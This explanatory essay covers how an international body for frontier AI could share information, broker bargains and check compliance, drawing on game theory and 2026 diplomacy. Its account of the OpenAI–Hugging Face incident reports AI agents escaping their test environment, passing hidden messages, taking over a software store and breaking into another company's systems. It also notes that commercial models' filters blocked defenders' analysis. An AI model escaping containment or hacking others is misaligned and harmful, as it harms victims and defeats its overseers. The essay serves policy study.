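# What an international body for frontier AI could do: information, bargaining and compliance

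## Why rivals in AI might want a common body

An international body for frontier AI is a proposed organisation through which governments would jointly oversee the most capable AI systems and their development. As of early December 2026, nobody has founded one. Governments, scientists and some AI companies have asked for one, and their proposals range from a panel of experts to an inspectorate. The proposed jobs fall into three groups: gathering and sharing information about what AI systems can do and where they have gone wrong, settling how the benefits and burdens are shared when developers hold back, and checking that everyone keeps their promises.

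Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer (a company or a state laboratory) produces such a model in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well or completes tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in FLOPs (single additions or multiplications). The term also refers to the chips themselves.

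A common rule of thumb estimates a training run's compute at six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with one trillion parameters on twenty trillion tokens (invented but plausible figures) would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second would need about 9,500 years, and a hundred thousand of them would need about five weeks. Many proposals for oversight start from compute because a run of this size requires a building full of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and outsiders have some hope of noticing both.

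Few organisations can pay for such a run. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are developing highly advanced models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also American, train large models too. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in test performance in March 2026. Lee adds that the United States still leads in private investment, while China is strong in research papers and patents.

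A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and with them the money for its next training run. Governments have more at stake. Lee lists productivity, military power and research capacity, and thinks a country that falls behind in AI could lose much more than one industry. Smaller countries worry about dependence. In June President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, Japan Today reported, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. Proposals for a general slowdown also raise suspicion, because a slowdown tends to keep the current leaders ahead. Lee suspects that some market leaders who call for restraint want to protect their own positions as well as humanity.

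### Restraint as a two-player game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives this fear a precise form. Let A and B be rival companies or states. In each period, each of them either races or restrains itself, for example by delaying a training run until the safety tests are finished. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

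| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing earns A one point more either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so in a single round both race and each gets 1. This happens even if neither side is reckless or unaware of the danger. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, and Lee uses that name for American and Chinese policy, since both governments presumably know that uncontrollable AI could be a catastrophe for each of them and neither wants to slow down first.

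Things change if A and B meet again and again. Suppose each follows a simple rule: restrain as long as the other does, and if the other ever races, race in every period after that. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next period compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Lasting restraint is then worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who breaks the pattern collects 4 once and 1 in every later period, worth 4 + w/(1 − w) in all. Restraint is at least as good when

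3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3w, so w must be at least one third. At w = 1/2, restraint is worth 6 and cheating 5. At w = 1/4, restraint is worth 4 and cheating about 4.33, so the deal fails.

One third is a low threshold, but the result shows only that restraint can last. Two players who expect each other to race will also keep racing forever, since neither gains by stopping first. The weight w reflects both patience and the chance that there is a next period at all. To reach one third, a player who would otherwise value the next period at 0.9 needs to believe that the game has at least a 37 percent chance of continuing.

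The calculation assumes that a cheater gains for one period and then returns to an even race. Many people in the field think a head start in AI could instead be permanent, for instance because advanced AI would speed up the building of its successor. Let p be the chance that racing alone for one period settles the contest, so that the winner collects 4 in all later periods too. The condition for restraint becomes w(1 − p) ≥ 1/3. If p is one half, the weight on the future has to reach two thirds. If p is above two thirds, no weight on the future is enough for the promise of cooperation to deter cheating. Much of the disagreement over whether an AI agreement is feasible is about how large p is, although people seldom put it in those terms.

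The 4 in the table is also open to dispute. A player who races alone may lose control of the resulting system and suffer part of the damage. If that risk lowers the value of racing alone below 3, restraint becomes the best response to restraint, even in a single round, and the only remaining problem is whether A can believe B. Lee thinks China is in roughly this position, because its leaders prize social stability and would have strong reasons to control an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder. Lee cites the country's recently released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 as a sign of this. Outsiders cannot easily tell which payoffs either government believes it faces.

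### What an institution could add

The American political scientist Robert Keohane worked on a version of this puzzle in the late 1970s. American dominance seemed to be fading, yet governments were coordinating their policies through institutions more than before. This conflicted with a prominent theory that states cooperate only when one dominant power, a hegemon, sets the rules and carries much of the burden. In the article "The Demand for International Regimes" (1982) and the book *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted the realist premise that states are self-interested and have no government above them. But he argued that such states will want institutions, because institutions supply information, make deals easier to reach and make cheating visible.

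Providing information is the first of the body's three jobs because the table above assumes that A and B can read it, but real developers don't fully know what their own next model will be able to do, and they know less about a rival's. Keohane borrowed a point from the economics of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the price of a good one, so honest sellers leave the market. Likewise, a government that can't tell a sincere partner from a deceptive one will offer very little. In AI, the useful information includes the results of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and incident reports (notices that an AI system caused serious harm, nearly did so, or escaped its limits). An international body could collect both and pass them on.

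The second job exists because "restrain" in the table could mean any of hundreds of agreements, which differ in who pauses, for how long, above what size of training run, and in return for what. Any agreement that gives A and B more than 1 each is better for both than a mutual race. The agreements that every party prefers to no deal make up the bargaining range, and each party will push for the one it likes best. Negotiating takes time and staff, and the number of negotiations grows quickly as more countries join. Twenty countries dealing with each other in pairs would have to reach 190 separate agreements, compared with one in a shared forum. A standing forum also lets governments trade across subjects, such as a concession on chips for a concession on safety testing.

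Checking promises, the third job, matters because the one-third result depends on B noticing at once when A cheats. If a secret training run stays hidden for n periods and the cheater collects 4 in each, the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ 1/3. The weight on the future must then be at least 0.58 for a delay of two periods and 0.76 for a delay of four. A body that shortens the delay makes restraint possible between less patient rivals. It needs no police force, because in Keohane's account states punish cheats themselves, by withdrawing their own cooperation and remembering who broke faith. The institution makes sure that states know about the breach and judge it by the same standard.

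States can want an institution and still fail to create one. Keohane's evidence came mostly from rich market economies that were political allies and traded heavily with each other, and the United States and China are much less friendly. Joseph Grieco went further in the best-known realist reply, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988). He objected that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with others, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the difference bothers it.

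If each side also puts weight k on its lead over the other, racing alone is worth 4 + 4k to A instead of 4, because A leads B by 4. The minimum weight on the future needed for restraint rises from one third to (1 + 4k)/(3 + 4k), which is about 0.71 when k = 1. Concern for relative gains also narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose a deal gives A 3.5 and B 2. In absolute terms, B gets twice what it would in a mutual race. But with k = 1, B refuses because it values the deal at only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 it gets by racing.

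Duncan Snidal answered in 1991 that this effect weakens as the number of players grows, since a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on several others. His answer is strong for trade among dozens of countries, but frontier AI has two leading states, so most of the realist objection still applies. A deal between them is still possible, but it would have to be close to balanced and would need faster detection of cheating than Keohane's theory alone suggests.

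### Where matters stand

The most prominent request for an international body so far is a joint statement that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It followed a run of accidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development.

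*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president, calls on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is an agreed level of ability above which special rules or consultations begin.

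The Call clearly covers information and checking, but barely touches on bargaining. States would convene once a model crossed a threshold, and the signatories want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they don't specify who would then have to stop doing what. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatures. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and governments would have to negotiate all of that. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call.

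Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland (both its president and its prime minister), Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined.

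Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on the list a day after the launch. By 28 October, more than 30 states and the European Commission had joined the Call, according to *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*, a report from Moldova's Deschide.md. That day Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a report from Romania's Cotidianul.

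Most of these countries are not players in the game described above. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) classes all the early signatories as at least arguably "middle powers". They mostly buy frontier AI and don't host the companies that make it. Many analysts think a standards body without American and Chinese backing would have little effect, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The signatories have some leverage as customers, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the makers of advanced chips depend on. But the restraint that matters would have to come mainly from the American and Chinese governments, which haven't signed.

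Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, said the speed of progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance. In the same Reporter.gr account, Støre says the American president thinks only beating China matters, a view concerned almost entirely with relative gains. Even so, American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns that same week.

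Some of the absent governments have moved closer. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the UN meeting that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year. On 9 November Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The signatories cite the Call as groundwork and commit to common evaluation methods and faster sharing of incident reports. On institutions they go less far than the Call, and agree only that it is worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google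 or Meta (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Less than a month later, on 3 December, Macron closed a conference in Paris by saying that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that they could win the AI race. Stubb, the Dutch prime minister and the president of the European Commission, all signatories of the Call, attended, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Lee similarly argues for an international AI organisation with agreed red lines, then advises South Korea to accelerate. This need not be hypocrisy, because in the game racing is the best reply as long as nobody has a binding promise from anybody else, even for people who would sincerely prefer the other outcome.

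The Call leaves the design of an institution open, and people who propose designs mostly borrow from four existing organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was set up in 1957, during the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from civilian use to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well its member states supervise their own aviation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental group without a founding treaty, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists the countries that fall short. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments, but does no research of its own and makes no rules.

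## Gathering and sharing information on capabilities and incidents

The four organisations that designers borrow from all depend on information that others produce. Even the IAEA's inspectors start from what states declare about their own nuclear material. An AI body would train no frontier models itself, so it too would depend on others, and nearly everything it learned would begin with a developer's staff noticing something and deciding to write it down.

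If an engineer sees that an AI system has broken out of its test environment, the developer first decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. If it is, the developer files a form with its national authority, which compares the form with the developer's logs, removes details that would help an attacker and forwards the rest to the international body. The body looks for similar cases and warns whoever is exposed, who can then patch a server or change a test. Each handover can cause delay or lose information, and outsiders see least of the first one, which happens inside the company.

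Evaluation results could be shared the same way. A score means little unless it comes with the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and a record of how hard testers tried to draw out its best performance, because a low score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers. A second institute could rerun a sample of the tests to check the results. Notices of planned large training runs would give the expected compute, site and start date, so that evaluators could arrange staff and governments could consult before a model crossed a threshold. Checking whether these notices are true is a problem for verification. Safety methods, such as a better way of isolating a model under test, are the easiest to share because recipients can check for themselves whether they work.

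Different users need this information at different speeds. A scientific assessment can take a year and should be public. Governments comparing unreleased models need secrecy and have weeks at most. A warning during an incident has to arrive within hours and can be two sentences long.

### A shared scientific assessment

Two groups already publish periodic assessments of AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. They can also write short briefs on single topics. The resolution limits the panel to non-military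 matters and gives it no right to enter laboratories, test models or demand documents.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern machine learning. About a hundred experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI, mostly its risks, and makes no policy recommendations. About thirty governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. The AI report's writers can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but no government has committed itself to their findings.

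An assessment like this could change what American and Chinese officials believe about the payoffs in the racing game without requiring either side to reveal secrets. But the American government voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the forty names by 117 votes to 2, and it declined to back the second edition of the Safety Report after supporting the first. Such assessments also lag behind development. The most troublesome AI system of summer 2026 was an internal prototype, and scientists who review published work could not assess it until its developer chose to write about it.

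### What governments tell each other in confidence

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, sometimes before release. The British and American ones are closest to the leading developers, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed rules for what they should pass on to their counterparts abroad. (AISI stands for AI safety institute. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

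For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it contains a company's proprietary or sensitive material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the information should be shared. If the answer to either is yes, it should be kept out of the network, though perhaps shared with a trusted ally. Less certain cases should be decided case by case.

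| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
| --- | --- |
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished safety research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed testing methods, evaluation results once a model is on the market |
| Keep out of the network for now | Evaluation results and model access before release, reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, model weights, private datasets, algorithmic secrets |

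The first tier benefits the two institutes because common standards spare their companies conflicting demands and give developers less reason to move to the laxest country. The dangers in the third tier are leaks and offended companies, which may stop cooperating with an institute that has no legal power to compel them. Leaks become more likely with each new member. If each member had a 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 4 percent with two members, 18 percent with ten and 45 percent with thirty.

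This scheme is cautious and gives an international body fairly little information. An evaluation result moves from the third tier to the second on the day the model is released, which is too late for anyone who wanted to influence the release. Cyber incident reports are in the third tier because they could show thieves where a company is weak. That is a good reason to withhold technical details until the company has fixed the flaw, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports and presents the framework as provisional.

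The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and China is not a member. As the new name suggests, members run joint tests and compare methods, which is mostly first-tier work. They can't require anything of a developer or of each other.

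Even the British institute, the best-connected member, needs the American government's permission for early access to American models. That government blocked the institute's access and later restored it. Britain could do little about this, because it had expertise and good relations with the companies but no authority over them. Any partner relying on British findings would have lost them too. An international body with the same kind of access could be blocked in the same way, unless the American government had bound itself by treaty to keep the access open.

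### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a much narrower agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries had already held a first dialogue that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

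A near miss at sea may have helped put AI on the agenda of the US-China trade talks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The story came out on 18 September and the trade delegations met on 20 September, which left little time to add a subject to the meeting. Neither government has connected the two events, so the link is a guess.

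The episode is still a useful test of the idea. The Americans would not have called Beijing about an AI incident, because until the last moment they thought they were dealing with smuggling. A channel used only for incidents already known to be caused by AI would miss cases like this. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes the reverse problem. If one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, he says, it is unclear how the first government would convince the second that the attack wasn't deliberate.

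To set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson recommends separating research accidents from deliberate attacks, and quickly informing the two leaders of anything involving nuclear command systems.

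The threshold is also a political question. According to Huxiu, the governments had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China objected to one side setting the definition alone. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November round should settle a shared grading of risks, then rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. This is quite close to Triolo's list, which suggests that the two sides at least see the same gaps.

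Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent had promised a direct alert channel and an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the meeting produced less. Bessent announced afterwards that the two sides had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more loosely that AI should remain under human control. Both versions are promises about conduct and don't set up any sharing of information.

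The separate AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of whether the dialogue met or what it produced, though the governments may have met quietly. So far the channel has no published definition of an incident, no deadline for a call and no named officials at either end.

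Even an established channel could go unused when it is needed. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they hardly used it afterwards, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance and the talks with Washington to run alongside it, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

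### The scientists' proposal for a registry

A hotline between two governments leaves no record that anyone else can learn from. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, published an open letter asking for such a record. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of a Reuters story, they want an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents involving AI systems that are skilled at hacking, which would eventually become public. The body would also set containment standards, or rules for keeping a model confined while developers train and test it. The signatories want frontier models kept "air-gapped" at first, with no connection to outside networks, and under independent oversight.

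They argue that voluntary promises are not enough. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an accord with the White House the month before, but it had no formal means of enforcement. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That is a fair answer for products on the European market, but a weaker one for models still in the laboratory, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The incidents that prompted the letter happened in tests.

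### What a registry would have changed at Hugging Face

The best-documented of these incidents began inside OpenAI and ended at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described a break-in that autonomous AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had gone looking for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

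| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages in a shared software store, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken over the store, and closes the gap | OpenAI's responders, and the maker of the store's software |
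| 8 July | A day after the tests resume, agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face noticed that week, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The public and the police |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI spots suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
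| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns of the warning signs in May and June |

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have written a full incident report alone. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the agents did on its machines, and knew which credentials they had taken. OpenAI knew which models were involved (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype), what task they had been given, which safeguards were off, how they got out and what had gone wrong before. A useful incident form would need the information from both companies, a list of other victims and a note of which flaws were still open.

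Incident reports would also need to allow for corrections. On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the agents had accessed customer data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) says they had reached five customer datasets. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI found the takeover of its software store on 5 July, so if a registry had existed with the same deadline, the report would have been due on 10 July. An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, and the break-in started the next day. The registry would have had hours to read the report, see who was at risk and send a warning.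 OpenAI could also reasonably have argued that an internal problem it had already fixed was not a serious breach.

A duty to report near misses would have allowed more time. A team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. By then, agents in other training runs had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. If Hugging Face had been told, it could have cancelled the exposed credentials and watched for more. But a useful warning would have depended on OpenAI understanding what it was seeing. By its own account, the people running its incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages even in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company thought it had fixed the problem when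 it resumed work.

Once the break-in was public, a registry's operator could have asked every developer to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face, which might have identified the agents up to three days earlier. The attack was already over, so this would mostly have helped the other services whose accounts the agents had used. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. An international body could also vet emergency responders in advance, so that developers would unlock their models for them.

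Other developers would probably have gained more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models only in the weeks after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If any of those break-ins happened before the attack, OpenAI could have learned from a confidential notice that test environments were failing in this way. The containment standard in the scientists' letter would have helped Hugging Face more than the registry. The agents escaped through a software service that linked their test environment to the outside, and an air gap would have removed that link. It would also have restricted research, since OpenAI points out that some of its work needs web browsing or software downloads.

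### Why reports go missing

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Those are normal consequences of breaking into another company's servers. They also show every other developer what disclosure can lead to. Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. Let d be the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having concealed it. Silence then costs d(R + F) on average, and reporting is the cheaper choice only if

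F ≥ R(1 − d)/d.

If the chance of discovery, d, is 50 percent, the penalty has to equal R. A near miss inside a company's own network has no victim to complain, so d might be 5 percent, and the penalty would have to be 19 times R. Fines that large are hard to pass into law, but reports of near misses would have helped most in July.

Aviation encourages reporting by reducing the risk to the person who reports. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. An AI reporting system could copy the waiver more easily than the anonymity. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a well-informed reader could still narrow down the source of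 a report with the names removed.

Public counts of AI incidents can't fill the gap. Huxiu cites Stanford University's figure of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent in a year. It also cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, with 306 in July. The two counts use different definitions and periods, and a rising total may mean more accidents or more people looking for them. Agreeing on what an incident is, a first-tier task, should therefore come early.

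A developer chooses what goes into its report, even when the report is long. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). OpenAI's August report met much of that request, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own findings. But according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, some matters remained undisclosed. OpenAI had invited the two groups in, whereas an inspector from an international body would need a right to see the logs whether or not the developer agreed.

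Governments also withhold information. The Pentagon declined to comment on the Chinese cargo ship story, and the UN panel could not take up such a case because its mandate excludes military matters. On the day the incident channel was announced, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government can pass on a warning without revealing trade secrets, but an official who has to decide within an hour may find it safer to send nothing.

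If every report must pass through the developer's home government, that government can block any of them. It would be harder to keep information from an international body if victims, outside researchers and company staff could report to it directly. They would often know only part of what happened, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, but Hugging Face's account reached the public five days before OpenAI's.

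## When shared information makes a race safer and when more dangerous

A registry or a hotline is worth building only if people behave better when they know more. Incident reports probably improve behavior, but in the best-known formal model of an AI race, news of how capable a rival's models are can make an accident more likely.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the two-team case, A and B each have a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success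 at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to B, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. B therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to

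s ≤ Δ/e.

A takes the safest level that meets this condition, up to 1. If the lead is small, that level is low.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks. With two teams, each team's best level of safety is s = c/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

Suppose μ = 2, e = 1, and A's capability is 1.5. If A knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent whenever B is weaker. Now suppose A and B each know both capabilities. If B is close behind at 1.4, A's lead is 0.1, so A chooses a safety of 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If B is far behind at 0.5, A can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

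Which effect dominates depends on how often races are close and how much the teams mind losing. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks for two teams:

| μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

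Total ignorance is the safest state in every row, but developers already know how good their own models are, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Disclosure raises the risk when μ = 2 but lowers it in the bottom row, where rivals are less hostile and skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

### How much a small lead decides

In that model the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the set-up and added luck. If A's score is ahead of B's by d, A wins with probability

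1/(1 + exp(−m·d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With m = 3, a lead of 0.1 wins 57 percent of the time. With m = 50 it wins 99 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit the result is the older model.

They found that open information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, open information becomes riskier at m = 6. A race at that value is very decisive, since a team that drops every precaution beats an equally capable, fully careful rival more than 99 percent of the time.

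Luck changes the risk in both worked examples. Solving their equations for m = 3, with both capabilities known, gives a risk of 33 percent in the close race, down from 90, because cutting corners now gains a team less. In the wide race the risk rises from zero to 12 percent, because B has little to lose, takes few precautions and sometimes wins by luck.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. It would be high if a short lead turns out to be permanent, and lower if rivals can copy most advances within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on speed. If AI follows the same path, disclosing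 capabilities is most useful early and becomes more dangerous later.

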